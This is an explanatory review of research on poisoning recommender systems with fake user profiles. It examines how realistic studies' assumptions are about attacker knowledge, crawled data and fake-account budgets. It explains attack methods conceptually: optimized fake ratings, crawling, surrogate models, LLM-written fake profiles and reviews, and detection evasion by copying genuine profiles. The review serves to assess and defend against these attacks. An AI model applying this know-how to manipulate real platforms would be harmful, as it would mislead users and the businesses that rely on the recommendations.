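# Attacker knowledge and fake-profile budgets in recommender poisoning research: how realistic are they?

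## How fake profiles poison a recommender, and what studies assume about the attacker

Online shops and media platforms use recommender systems to select products, films or videos that each visitor may like. Many use collaborative filtering, which predicts what one person will like from the recorded behaviour of many others. Almost anyone can open an account and add to that record, so a seller can try to promote a product by adding false behaviour. Researchers call this data poisoning, and older papers call it "shilling" or "profile injection".

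Concern about fake profiles is more than twenty years old. *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (Lam and Riedl, 2004) cited Sony Pictures, which admitted in 2001 that it had promoted films with quotes from invented critics, and Amazon, which had found its recommenders open to abuse at least twice. Since then, researchers have designed many attacks and tested them on public rating datasets. The damage they report can be large, but it depends on what they assume the attacker knows and how many accounts they let the attacker control.

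### What a recommender learns from a table of ratings

A recommender learns from a rating matrix, a table of users by items. Each filled cell records an interaction between a user and an item, such as a rating, click or purchase. Interactions other than ratings, such as clicks and watch time, are called implicit feedback, and outsiders cannot see most of them. Most cells are empty. In MovieLens 100K, a public set of film ratings used throughout this literature, 943 users gave 100,000 ratings to 1,682 films, which fills about 6 percent of the table.

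Here is an invented miniature, with ratings from 1 to 5. The two fake rows at the bottom join later.

| | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D | Film T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 5 | 2 | | |
| Ben | 4 | 5 | | | |
| Cleo | 2 | 4 | | 5 | |
| Dev | | 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Fake 1 | 4 | 5 | | | 5 |
| Fake 2 | 4 | 5 | | | 5 |

Matrix factorization is a common way to fill in the blanks. It gives each user and each item a short vector (a list of numbers) and scores a pair by the product of their vectors: multiply the first numbers together, multiply the second numbers together, and add. Training searches for the vectors that solve this problem:

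minimize Σ (known rating − user vector · item vector)² + λ × (sum of squared vector lengths)

The first part favors vectors that reproduce the known ratings. The second part favors short vectors, and λ sets how strongly. The second part also determines which vector is chosen when several fit the ratings equally well.

In the miniature, Ana and Ben have the vector (2, 1), and Cleo and Dev have (1, 2). Film A has (2, 0), B has (2, 1), C has (0, 2) and D has (1, 2). These vectors reproduce every genuine rating of films A to D exactly. Film T has only one genuine rating, a 1 from Dev, and the shortest vector that fits it is (0.2, 0.4). Ana has not seen D or T. Her predicted rating is 2×1 + 1×2 = 4 for D and 2×0.2 + 1×0.4 = 0.8 for T, so the system recommends D.

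A fake profile is an account the attacker controls, together with the interactions it makes to influence training. The target item, which the attacker wants the system to recommend more often (or, in some attacks, less often), is film T. The two fake profiles copy Ben's ratings of A and B and give T a 5. Films A and B are filler items, which are items other than the target that a fake profile interacts with to look normal or to steer the model. Because the fake profiles share Ben's ratings of A and B, they get his vector, (2, 1). The vector for T must now produce a rating of 1 for Dev and 5 for the fake profiles, and with the user vectors held fixed, only (3, −1) does that. Ana's predicted rating for T becomes 2×3 − 1×1 = 5. T overtakes D at the top of her list and Ben's, although the attacker has not changed either account. Cleo shares Dev's taste, and her predicted rating for T stays at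 1.

None of this happens until retraining, when the platform updates the deployed model on newer data, either in periodic batches or continuously.

The hit ratio, or HR@K, is the share of evaluated genuine users whose top K recommendations include the target item. Here HR@1 rises from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4, or 0.5. The fake-user fraction is the number of fake profiles divided by the number of genuine users in the training data. Here it is 2 divided by 4, or 50 percent, which is very high because the table is tiny. T was also an easy target because it had only one genuine rating to outweigh. Lam and Riedl hypothesized that in real systems, too, items with fewer ratings are easier to manipulate.

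Poisoning also works against nearest-neighbour filtering, an older family of methods than matrix factorization. Instead of using vectors, these methods look up the users whose past ratings correlate best with yours. Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues give an example in *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems*. The genuine user who best matches a reader called Alice has a correlation of 0.94 with her and rated the attacker's book 2, so the system predicts a 2 for Alice. After the attacker adds three fake profiles, one of which correlates perfectly with Alice, the prediction rises to 5.

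### The attack as a two-level problem

In the miniature it was easy to see which ratings the fake profiles should give. With thousands of items it is not, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, turned the choice into an optimization problem. They start from a genuine rating matrix G with m users. The attacker may add αm fake profiles, each of which rates at most B items within the allowed scale. Write F for the fake ratings and θ for everything the model learns. Then:

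Outer level: choose F, within the budget, to maximize R(θ(F)).

Inner level: θ(F) is the θ that minimizes the training loss on G and F together.

R is the attacker's payoff. It can be the sum of a film's predicted ratings over all genuine users if the attacker is promoting the film, or the total change in the system's predictions if the attacker wants to sabotage the system. *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2018) sets up the same kind of problem with the target item's hit ratio as the payoff. The recommender in that paper takes a random walk through the network of users and items and recommends the items where the walk ends up most often.

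The problem is hard because its levels are linked. Every change to a fake rating changes the trained model, and the fake ratings affect the attacker's objective only through that model. To improve F step by step, the attacker has to know how the objective responds to a small change in one fake rating. By the chain rule, this response has two factors: how the objective changes with the model, and how the model changes with the fake rating. The first is simple calculus. The second is harder because θ(F) is the result of a training run and has no formula.

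Li and colleagues get around this with a standard observation. When training has finished, no small change to the vectors can lower the loss any further, so the slope of the loss is zero. Differentiating that condition yields the missing factor. Holding the user vectors fixed, when a fake profile with vector u raises its rating of an item by a small amount, the item's vector moves at the rate

(λI + S)⁻¹ u

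Here I is the identity matrix. Each rater's vector multiplied by its own transpose gives a small square matrix, and S is the sum of these matrices over everyone who rated the item, genuine or fake.

This expression shows why an exact solution seems to require both the data and the model. The penalty λ, the length of the vectors and the zero-slope condition all belong to the model. The sum S runs over the genuine people who rated the item, and their vectors come from training on the whole rating matrix. In the miniature, with λ = 1, a single fake profile and the user vectors held fixed, one extra star for T from the fake profile raises Ana's predicted rating by 0.7. If ten more genuine users with Ana's taste had already rated T, the same extra star would raise her prediction by only 0.09. An attacker who can't see those ten ratings doesn't know which of the two effects to expect.

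Li and colleagues also used the matrix to disguise fake profiles. A simple statistical test on which films each profile had rated could separate normal users from fake profiles that rated films at random. They therefore built a second version of the attack, which starts from the mean and spread of each film's genuine ratings and stays close to them. The same test could no longer distinguish these profiles from normal users, though the attack did slightly less damage.

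An attacker without such access can approximate the target system, usually with a surrogate model, which is a recommender the attacker trains privately and uses to design fake profiles. The quality of the approximation depends on how closely the surrogate's data and design resemble the real ones.

Even with full knowledge, an attacker can only approximate the most damaging attack. Fang and colleagues describe their version of the problem as NP-hard, so no known method solves it exactly at realistic sizes. They approximate a solution by adding fake profiles one at a time, replacing the hit ratio with a smoother function, and treating whole-star ratings as continuous numbers during the search. Li and colleagues' main algorithm picks the films for each fake profile at random and then optimizes only the ratings. These experiments measure the damage that one competent search found, and the maximum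 for the same budget could be higher.

### From public averages to the whole matrix

The first studies assumed attackers who knew much less. Lam and Riedl's attacker had no access to the rating matrix and could obtain only broad statistics and other public information. Their simpler attack drew its filler ratings from a bell curve around the average of all ratings, 3.6 stars. Their stronger attack centred each rating on the average for that film. Sites often publish such averages, as MovieLens did, and the Internet Movie Database offered similar figures. Lam and Riedl also listed required knowledge and cost among the basic dimensions of an attack, and suggested that measuring both cost and benefit would show whether an attack was worthwhile.

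Earlier work by O'Mahony and colleagues considered a more powerful attacker. *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation*, by Burke, Mobasher and colleagues, describes this "perfect knowledge" attack, in which the fake profiles match the genuine ones exactly except for their bias towards the target item. Burke and colleagues accept that the assumption simplifies the analysis, but doubt that a real attacker could be so accurate.

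Mobasher, Burke and colleagues, from the same research group at DePaul University, then divided the effort of an attack into two parts in *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*. Knowledge cost is the effort of gathering information, and execution cost is the effort of entering the profiles and ratings. Much of their work looks for attacks with a low knowledge cost. A "bandwagon" attack needs only a list of current bestsellers. A "segmented" attack needs a few titles that one group of customers is known to love, and their test used five horror films, including *Psycho* and *Jaws*. The group's later journal article, *Toward trustworthy recommender systems* (2007), took the same approach and used simulations to find out which attacks were both successful and practical. Williams and colleagues, also from the group, thought it unlikely or even unrealistic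 that an attacker would know all the ratings in a real system, and they based part of their detection method on the mistakes that less informed attackers would make.

Li and colleagues object that the older attacks could not be tuned to a specific algorithm, so tests based on them might seriously underestimate a capable attacker. They instead assume an attacker who knows everything about the system. They concede that this "seems extreme", but defend it as a way to assess robustly how vulnerable these systems are to highly motivated attackers. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the opponent knows everything about it except the secret key. They add that finding out the algorithm, or even its settings, is not so difficult, for instance with help from an insider.

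This is a sound argument for assuming that the attacker knows the algorithm, but a weaker one for assuming that the attacker knows the data. The closest thing a recommender has to a cryptographic secret key is its private record of what millions of people have clicked and rated. An insider who can describe the algorithm may still be unable to hand over the rating matrix. Fang and colleagues justify the assumption about data separately, writing that the matrix is "usually publicly available" and that the attacker can collect all or at least part of it. Whether that is true may vary by platform.

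Fang and colleagues also use labels that are now standard. In a white-box attack the attacker knows the algorithm and its parameters, in a grey-box attack only the algorithm, and in a black-box attack neither. These labels cover what the attacker knows about the model, not the data. In their black-box test, the attacker designs fake profiles for a graph-based recommender, but the platform uses matrix factorization. The attacker still has ratings to work from. A reader who sees "black-box" in an abstract therefore still needs to check how much of the rating matrix the attacker holds.

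Later work extended the optimized attacks. *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (2020), for example, applied them to matrix factorization systems that output a ranked list, and added a way to find the users most influential for a given target item.

The table sets out what six of these studies assume.

| Study | Data the attacker sees | Knowledge of the model | Fake-user fraction |
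|---|---|---|---|
| Lam and Riedl | Overall rating statistics, or the public average for each film | General type (nearest-neighbour) | 0.3, 0.7 and 1.3% (25, 50 and 100 profiles) |
| Burke and colleagues, on the perfect knowledge attack | Exact distribution of genuine profiles | General type (nearest-neighbour) | Not fixed |
| Mobasher and colleagues, segmented attack | A few titles popular with one group | General type (item-based) | Up to 15% |
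| Williams and colleagues | Overall or per-film averages, or a few popular titles | General type | 1% in the main comparison, up to 15% elsewhere |
| Li and colleagues | Whole rating matrix | Algorithm and parameters | Adjustable (α) |
| Fang and colleagues, white-box setting | Whole rating matrix | Algorithm and parameters | 0.5, 1, 3 and 5%; 3% by default |

### Where one to five percent comes from

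The convention in the last column developed less deliberately than those in the others. Lam and Riedl added 25, 50 or 100 fake profiles to a data set of 7,463 users, which is between 0.3 and 1.3 percent. The DePaul group switched from counts to percentages. Williams and colleagues measured the size of an attack as a percentage of the users present before it, and explained that with roughly 1,000 people in MovieLens 100K, a 1 percent attack meant 10 profiles. Their charts, and those of Mobasher and colleagues, went up to 15 percent.

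Later studies used the same unit and often the same data set. Fang and colleagues tested 0.5, 1, 3 and 5 percent on MovieLens 100K and on a set of Amazon video ratings with 5,073 users. They explain that there should be some limit because attackers have finite resources and want to avoid detection. They also cite evidence on the number of fake accounts that compromised computers typically maintain, but they do not calculate the four percentages from it.

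The convention thus seems to come more from the size of the test data than from any observation of attackers. In a data set of 943 users, 1 percent is about the smallest attack that still involves a handful of accounts, and 5 percent is 47 accounts. Percentages are convenient for comparing data sets of different sizes and are fine for describing an experiment. They become a claim about attackers only when someone applies them to a platform with a known number of users.

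### Worst case and likelihood

A poisoning study can help answer two questions: how much harm a capable attacker could do to a given system with a given number of accounts, and how likely someone is to manage it. Researchers do not always say which question they mean, and an assumption that is reasonable for the first can be wrong for the second.

Mobasher and colleagues discuss an attack that builds fake profiles around one specific user's favourite items. They call it impractical because an attacker would have to know each victim's tastes, but they include it because it gives an upper bound on what other attacks of that type could achieve. Li and colleagues assume full knowledge for the same purpose. An operator comparing two algorithms or testing a defence has good reason to assume a well-informed attacker, because secrets leak and a defence that withstands such an attacker deserves some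 trust.

Kerckhoffs' principle concerns what an attacker might know, so it does not justify assuming a large number of fake accounts. An attacker who wants an extra hundred thousand accounts has to create and maintain them. A study that gives its attacker 3 percent of all users measures the worst case for that budget, but does not show whether anyone could control that many accounts. A reviewer can reasonably accept full knowledge in a paper about worst cases and still ask its authors to justify their fake-user fraction.

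For the second question, all the assumptions have to hold in practice at the same time. If some attackers could copy the rating matrix and others could run thousands of accounts, but none could do both, an attack that needs both is unrealistic. Modest assumptions about knowledge don't make an attack realistic on their own. Lam and Riedl's attacker needs little more than public averages, but each fake profile rates all 3,404 films in the system. A hundred such profiles make up 1.3 percent of the users and add about 340,000 ratings to the one million genuine ones. Lam and Riedl said they were not trying to make the attacks cheap or hard to detect. They showed that the attacks moved the system's average prediction error, which operators might watch for signs of trouble, by at most 0.023 of a star. But a simple count of ratings per account would probably have exposed the fake profiles.

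## Checking how much interaction data the attacker could see

Lam and Riedl's attacker relied on averages that websites publish, but many later attacks need individual ratings, often all of them. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems*, compared thirteen earlier attacks and listed ten as requiring the entire rating matrix. That count is slightly too high, because two of the ten are simple attacks that can run on averages and a list of popular titles. Most of the others need data that an outsider may struggle to get.

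### What an outsider can see

*On the Feasibility of Crawling-based Attacks against Recommender Systems*, by Aiolli, Conti and colleagues, describes how anyone with a browser can open an Amazon product page, read its reviews, then open a reviewer's page and read that person's other public reviews. Many sites also display totals, such as the number of reviews Booking.com shows for each hotel in its search results.

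Other interactions leave no public trace. Visitors to an online shop cannot see which products other people clicked on or how long they looked, and visitors to a video service cannot see how long other people watched. Most purchases are also private, because a customer who buys something without reviewing it adds nothing to the product page. Some services publish view counts or sales figures, but these give only the column totals of the rating matrix, not which users contributed to them.

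| Data | Who can see it | What an outsider learns |
|---|---|---|
| Signed reviews and star ratings | Anyone, on sites such as Amazon | Individual cells, for people who post |
| Average ratings and review counts | Anyone, on many sites | Column averages and totals |
| Published research datasets | Anyone | Individual cells from an earlier period |
| Purchases without a review | The buyer and the platform | At most a total |
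| Clicks and watch time | The user and the platform | At most a total |

Experiments on implicit feedback tend to blur this distinction. Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, attacked a recommender that learns from implicit feedback, but they had no click logs. Instead, they replaced every MovieLens star rating with a 1 and every blank with a 0, and did much the same with tags that listeners had given to artists on Last.fm. Zhang, Tian and colleagues, in *Data Poisoning Attack against Recommender System Using Incomplete and Perturbed Data*, converted MovieLens and Amazon ratings in the same way. The simulated attacker therefore reads a table of "clicks" made from published ratings. A real service with this kind of model keeps the equivalent table on its own servers.

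The small example in the previous section shows why hidden interactions matter. An extra star from a fake profile had much less effect on film T if ten people with Ana's taste had already rated it. Suppose the platform also learns from what people watch, and those ten people watched the film without reviewing it. An attacker who reads only the reviews will overestimate the effect of the extra star.

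Fang and colleagues describe earlier work by Calandrino and colleagues, who showed that someone who tracks a site's public recommendations over time could infer what a particular person had privately bought or rated. The method is useful only when these histories are not already public, and it targets one person at a time rather than recovering the whole interaction matrix.

### Is the matrix usually public?

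Fang and colleagues defended giving their attacker full knowledge by saying that the matrix is usually public. Huang and colleagues argue similarly that users' ratings on Amazon and Yelp are public, so an attacker can collect them with a crawler, a program that opens web pages and saves their contents.

There is some evidence for this. Two of the datasets that Aiolli and colleagues use began as crawls. The FilmTrust dataset is a copy of the entire website from June 2011, and the BookCrossing dataset comes from a four-week crawl of the book-sharing site in 2004. Both are small. FilmTrust has 1,507 users, and BookCrossing has 1,891 after removing people with fewer than ten ratings.

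Zhang and colleagues say that assuming full access is often impractical because providers may restrict access to the data, limit downloads, or alter records to protect privacy, and because attackers have limited resources. Aiolli and colleagues add that large sites defend themselves against crawlers with CAPTCHAs, temporary blocks and permanent bans. Attackers can disguise their traffic, but the sites look for that too. Aiolli and colleagues also claim that attackers in practice never have easy access to the full matrix, but this is hard to reconcile with their own work, since they had a copy of FilmTrust themselves.

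The claim that the matrix is usually public thus seems fair for a small site whose recommender learns from public ratings. It is doubtful for a large shop, where the reviews are public but slow to copy and omit most purchases. It is wrong for a service that learns mainly from clicks or watch time. Fang and colleagues include YouTube, Netflix and Huawei's app store among their examples of deployed recommenders, and none of these publishes who watched or installed what.

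### What a crawl is worth

Aiolli and colleagues tested what an attacker could do with only crawled data. They treated each of seven public datasets as a website with one page per user and one per item. The crawler starts with only the target item's page. Each page it opens lists every rating by that user or for that item, with links to the corresponding items or users.

The researchers compared several rules for choosing the next page. The simplest picks at random from the pages discovered so far, and a variant first flips a coin to choose between a user and an item. A breadth-first crawler opens pages in the order it found them. A backlink crawler opens the page with the most known links. The team's own version, backlink++, uses the true number of ratings, which sites such as Booking.com display in advance. A sixth rule, based on Google's PageRank, took too much computing to be practical.

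In the miniature example, a crawler that starts at film T finds Dev, and Dev's page leads to films B, C and D. Each film has one known link, so the backlink rule cannot choose between them. Backlink++ chooses B because its public count is four, and opening B reveals Ana, Ben and Cleo. After three pages, the crawler has found every genuine user and seven of the twelve genuine ratings.

The two backlink rules collected data well. On the small datasets they almost always covered more than 60 percent of the graph, while the random rules did poorly. Aiolli and colleagues also checked whether the crawled data could identify a given user's neighbours, meaning the users most similar to them. They recovered up to 90 percent of the true neighbours on a small dataset and up to 65 percent on a mid-sized one. A competitor might find that information valuable.

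Using the data in an attack was harder. The target system was a nearest-neighbour recommender that used 40 neighbours, and the target item came from the second most popular fifth of the catalogue. The crawler stopped after opening 0.5 percent of the pages. The attacker then added fake profiles equal to 5 percent of the dataset, or about 24,000 accounts for the Netflix data.

Two of the five types of attack were Lam and Riedl's, which later papers call the random attack (the simpler one) and the average attack. Two more were versions of the bandwagon attack. The fifth, a sampling attack, copies genuine profiles and gives the target item the highest rating. The page counts in the table follow from the 0.5 percent limit.

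| Dataset | Users | Items | Cells filled | Pages opened | Attacks using crawled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FilmTrust | 1,507 | 2,071 | 1.13% | 18 | Worked, except with the random crawler |
| BookCrossing | 1,891 | 17,631 | 0.28% | 98 | Failed |
| MovieLens 100K | 943 | 1,639 | 6.47% | 13 | Not reported |
| MovieLens 1M | 6,040 | 3,691 | 4.49% | 49 | Mostly short of the top 10 |
| Goodreads | 18,891 | 25,475 | 0.29% | 222 | Failed |
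| MovieLens 20M | 138,493 | 26,164 | 0.55% | 823 | Failed |
| Netflix | 480,188 | 17,770 | 1.18% | 2,490 | Failed |

On the three datasets with detailed results, the attacks raised the target's predicted rating by about one point, but in most cases this did not lift it into any user's top ten. Aiolli and colleagues conclude that such attacks can succeed on small, fairly dense systems but hardly ever do on large ones. Size seems to matter more than density, since FilmTrust is no denser than the Netflix data. Aiolli and colleagues attribute the FilmTrust result to its small number of items and how its ratings are distributed.

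It is less clear that missing data caused the failures. On BookCrossing the attacks also failed when the attacker had the full matrix, so more crawling would not have helped. The paper gives no full-matrix results for the three largest datasets. Four of the five attacks use the data only to estimate averages and identify popular titles, and a modest sample is enough for that. When a random attack fails on 20 million ratings, the cause is more likely to be the attack itself, or a recommender that uses only a person's 40 nearest neighbours, than missing data.

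The experiment is therefore good evidence that old attacks built on crawled data do not work against a simple recommender at scale. It does not cover matrix factorization and neural recommenders, or the optimized attacks of the past decade, which make more use of the data.

The 0.5 percent limit is also open to question. Aiolli and colleagues plausibly expect a real crawler to reach a much smaller share of a large site, though 2,490 pages is not many for a determined attacker. However, the simulation lets one visit reveal every rating of a film. The average film in the Netflix data has more than 5,600 ratings, which a real site would spread over many pages.

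After each attack, Aiolli and colleagues used two standard statistics to look for the fake profiles. One measures how far a user's ratings are from each item's average, with more weight on items that few people have rated. The other measures how widely the user's filler ratings vary. They counted a profile as detected if either value differed significantly from the average user's.

| Dataset | Random, average and bandwagon attacks, full matrix | The same attacks, crawled data | Sampling attack, full matrix | Sampling attack, crawled data |
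|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | 98–100% detected | 84–100% | 10% | 6–8% |
| FilmTrust | 100% | 5–100% | 8% | 2–3% |
| BookCrossing | 100% | 0–32% | 7% | 0% |

The 5 percent on FilmTrust, from the average attack with the random crawler, is an outlier. Every other crawl-based figure for those four attacks on that dataset is at least 75 percent. The sampling attack nearly always escaped detection because its profiles are genuine ones with a single rating added or changed. A crawl can supply those genuine profiles, since a user's page contains a complete one to copy. Access to individual ratings can thus help an attacker avoid detection even when it adds little to the attack's power. The tables do not report how many genuine users the same test would have flagged, so they cannot show whether the test would be practical for a platform.

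### When part of the matrix is enough

Huang and colleagues reached a more worrying result with a stronger attack. They attacked NeuMF, which combines matrix factorization with a small neural network. The attacker trains its own NeuMF model on the available ratings, adjusts it to favour the target item, and gives each fake profile the filler items that the model predicts the fake user would like.

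They tested it on MovieLens 1M with 5 percent fake profiles. In one version the attacker could see 30 percent of each user's ratings, and in another, all the ratings of 30 percent of the users. The last column converts the hit ratios into numbers of people.

| Attack | Data | HR@10 | Genuine users reached, of 6,040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.0017 | 10 |
| Random | Little more than a list of items | 0.0069 | 42 |
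| Bandwagon | Full matrix | 0.0080 | 48 |
| Huang and colleagues | 30% of users | 0.0091 | 55 |
| Huang and colleagues | 30% of ratings | 0.0092 | 56 |
| Huang and colleagues | Full matrix | 0.0099 | 60 |

With the full matrix, the attack raised the hit ratio by 0.0082. The random attack, which picks its filler items at random, raised it by 0.0052, or 63 percent as much. Seeing 30 percent of the ratings and using them well added another 0.0023, or about 14 people. Seeing the remaining 70 percent added 0.0007, or about four people.

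The attack still worked with partial data, but mainly because the data contributed little to it. Most of the effect came from 302 accounts giving the target item a high rating. The results are averages over five target items, so a gap of 0.0007 could easily be chance. The bandwagon attack's result fell from 0.0080 to 0.0060 when the attacker had 30 percent of the ratings, a surprisingly large loss for a method that uses them only to find popular items.

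The result is limited in two ways. First, Huang and colleagues did not repeat the partial-data test on unpopular target items, although they note that attackers usually want to promote such items. Knowledge helped more for these items. With the full matrix, the optimized attack reached 0.0060 and the random attack 0.0024. Second, the attacker in the partial-data tests still knew the structure of the target's neural network. A separate test removed that knowledge but gave the attacker the full matrix.

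The percentage of data an attacker sees is also a poor guide to the amount. MovieLens 1M has about 166 ratings per user, so an attacker who sees 30 percent of them still has about 50 per user. An attacker who sees all of the Amazon video dataset that Zhang and colleagues use has only seven interactions per user.

Zhang and colleagues designed attacks for incomplete and noisy data. A blank cell in the attacker's copy can mean that the person never chose the item or that the record is missing. A filled cell can be a real interaction or noise that the platform added for privacy. Their main method, RAPU-G, estimates which explanation is more likely and gives more weight to cells that are more likely to be accurate.

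Each user and each item gets two estimated shares: the share of its records that survived, and the share of surviving records that nobody altered. For a given cell, K is the average of the user's and the item's survival shares, and Γ is the average of their unaltered shares. Write p for the surrogate model's prediction, a for the average value of all cells, and N(0; m) for the height at 0 of a bell curve centred on m. Multiplying the paper's two estimates together gives the weight of a blank cell as real evidence of taste:

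K Γ N(0; p) / ( K [Γ N(0; p) + (1 − Γ) N(0; a)] + 1 − K )

The paper starts with 0.8 for both shares and a standard deviation of 0.3. With these values and an average cell of 0.06, as in MovieLens 100K, a blank cell gets a weight of 0.66 if the surrogate predicts 0.1 for it, because the blank is unsurprising. If the surrogate predicts 0.9, the weight is 0.02, because the blank looks like a missing record. The method then retrains the surrogate with these weights, re-estimates the shares, and repeats. In the two-level problem from the previous section, this procedure replaces the part of the inner level that fits the genuine ratings.

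A faster method, RAPU-R, works backwards from the goal. To recommend the target item to a user, the system has to learn an item vector closer to that user's vector. RAPU-R calculates which user vector would pull the item that way, then searches for filler items that would give a fake profile that vector. It searches only the most popular tenth of the catalogue, because popular items still have enough records for a reliable estimate when much of the data is missing.

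In the main test, the attacker held 90 percent of the real interactions plus random false ones equal to 10 percent of the original data, and did not know the target's model. A hit meant that any of five target items appeared in a user's top 50, so the figures are not comparable with those of Huang and colleagues. These are the results for 3 percent fake profiles against a matrix factorization recommender:

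| Attack | MovieLens 100K | Amazon video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0541 | 0.0074 |
| Random | 0.0666 | 0.0913 |
| Best earlier attack | 0.0783 | 0.1297 |
| RAPU-R | 0.0945 | 0.1212 |
| RAPU-G | 0.0950 | 0.1482 |

RAPU-G came first in 21 of the 24 combinations of dataset, recommender and number of fake profiles. Against two neural recommenders on MovieLens, its results barely changed as Zhang and colleagues removed more of the data, while the best earlier attack got weaker. The random attack's gain over the unattacked system was 31 percent of RAPU-G's on MovieLens and 60 percent on the Amazon data. Knowledge therefore mattered more here than in Huang and colleagues' test, at least on MovieLens. But an attacker who holds nine-tenths of the real interactions still has nearly an insider's access to the data.

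### Profiles written by language models

Attackers can also use language models to make up for missing data, because the models have learned from public text what kinds of people like what kinds of things. Two papers from 2025 use them in very different ways.

Yang and colleagues' system, RAGAN, has a language model write a review to accompany each fake rating. They tested it with 3 percent fake profiles on small Amazon and Yelp datasets of 1,429 to 2,928 users. Halving the attacker's data weakened the attack only slightly. On Yelp, against matrix factorization, HR@10 was 0.2383 with half the interactions and 0.2494 with all of them. Across the three recommenders that use only ratings, HR@10 fell by 4 to 14 percent on Yelp and on the Amazon musical instruments data. A random attack on Yelp reached an HR@10 of 0.0939, far below RAGAN's.

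RAGAN still needs a lot of data. It learns its rating patterns from half of the real matrix, and its language model imitates real reviews. The fake reviews cannot directly affect recommenders that don't use text. They can help only through the attacker's surrogate, which uses reviews and guides the choice of fake ratings.

In *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the attacker has no access to the rating matrix. The attack system, Agent4SR, prompts the language model GPT-4o-mini to describe a person who would like the target item, including age, occupation and habits, and then to check that this person would like it. It keeps a varied selection of these characters. Each one looks through batches of items that the platform displays, chooses some, and rates and reviews them consistently with its earlier choices.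 The reviews also mention features that the other items share with the target.

Gu and colleagues added 5 percent fake profiles to three small Amazon datasets of 880 to 3,441 users. The table compares HR@10 with the best simple attack in each case. NMF is a form of matrix factorization and NeuNMF is a neural version.

| Recommender and dataset | Best simple attack | Agent4SR |
|---|---|---|
| NMF, books | 0.1886 | 0.1891 |
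| NMF, car products | 0.0320 | 0.0618 |
| NMF, pet supplies | 0.1160 | 0.0934 |
| NeuNMF, books | 0.0438 | 0.0548 |
| NeuNMF, car products | 0.0142 | 0.0225 |
| NeuNMF, pet supplies | 0.1575 | 0.1885 |

Agent4SR came out ahead in five of the six comparisons, but its lead on books against NMF was fewer than two people. Against recommenders that also use reviews, its hit ratios were between 0.003 and 0.027, usually just ahead of the best alternative. In all three NMF rows, the best simple attack was a weakened version of the DePaul group's segmented attack, because Gu and colleagues lacked the data to pick one group's favourites and used the most popular items instead.

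The language model's general knowledge seems to contribute to the attack's success. When Gu and colleagues replaced the inferred characters with random ones, the hit ratio on books against one of the review-reading recommenders fell from 0.0112 to 0.0078. They also suggest that the attack did best on books because the model knows more about them. GPT-4o-mini is a small model and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the thin margins do not mark the limit of what this approach can do.

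The claim that the attacker has no access to the interaction matrix needs qualifying, because the simulated platform shows items to the fake users with a probability that depends on each item's popularity, which Gu and colleagues calculate from the real data. This is a reasonable simplification, since a real account would also see popular items when it logs in. But it gives the attacker an accurate sense of popularity without any effort, and a live site might show new accounts something quite different.

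### Why a random sample is easier to use than a crawl

Most tests of partial knowledge take the target system's training matrix and remove part of it. Zhang and colleagues explain in an appendix that they draw each user's records at random. Huang and colleagues do not describe how they chose their 30 percent, but random selection is the usual method. Sampling the target's own data at random helps the attacker in several ways.

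A random sample preserves proportions. If an item has 100 ratings, a 30 percent sample will contain about 30 of them, give or take five, so popular items still look popular. A crawl doesn't preserve proportions, because the backlink rules send the crawler to the busiest pages first, so it collects too many bestsellers and too many users who rate a great many items. An attacker can use public review counts to correct the popularity figures, but not the skewed sample of users' tastes.

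Random gaps are spread thinly, so every user and item keeps some records. RAPU-G suits such gaps because it fills in a user's missing records from that user's remaining records and those of other users. After a crawl, however, the attacker may know everything about a few dozen users and nothing about thousands of others. The missing users may differ from the crawled ones, and the attacker has no way to check.

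A crawl does have the advantage of capturing whole profiles. If two people have rated the same 40 films, a 30 percent sample of ratings keeps both ratings for only 9 percent of those films, or about four, which is fewer than the five shared items Aiolli and colleagues required to calculate a similarity. Huang and colleagues' second test avoids this problem by using complete profiles for 30 percent of the users, but it still draws those users from the target's own data.

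The sample is also up to date and records the right kind of behaviour, while an old public dataset may have neither advantage. The 2004 BookCrossing crawl contains no books published since then, and a seller will often want to promote a new one. Its ratings may come from people who have left the site, and they don't show what users clicked. None of the studies above tested an attack on a current system using an older dataset or one from another service. Until someone runs that comparison, a result such as "30 percent is enough" applies only to 30 percent of the target's own records.

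### Questions to ask about a study's data

- What does the target system learn from, and could an outsider see it? If the model learns from clicks or watch time and the attacker has a table of them, the study has assumed access to private logs, even if the experiment used public ratings in their place.
- Where did the attacker's data come from? The answer may be in an appendix. A sample of the target's own training data tests whether an attack can cope with gaps, which is different from testing what an outsider could collect.
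- How many interactions per user and per item did the attacker have? A percentage means little without this, since 30 percent of MovieLens 1M contains more per user than the whole of some Amazon datasets.
- How well did a random attack do with the same number of fake profiles? Subtract the unattacked hit ratio from both results. If the random attack achieves most of the gain, the study's assumption about data hardly affects its conclusion, and the number of accounts deserves more scrutiny.
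- Did the attacker lack data and knowledge of the model in the same experiment? Two separate tests, each with one handicap, do not show that the attack survives both.
- If the attacker supposedly has no matrix, what else gives away information about it? Item averages, popularity rankings and the items shown to fake accounts can all come from the full data, and a real attacker would need some way to obtain each of them.

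## Checking what the attacker is assumed to know about the model

An attacker who has the interaction data still has to predict how fake profiles will affect the platform's recommender. In the two-level problem, the attacker makes this prediction at the inner level, by training a model on the genuine ratings G and the fake ratings F.

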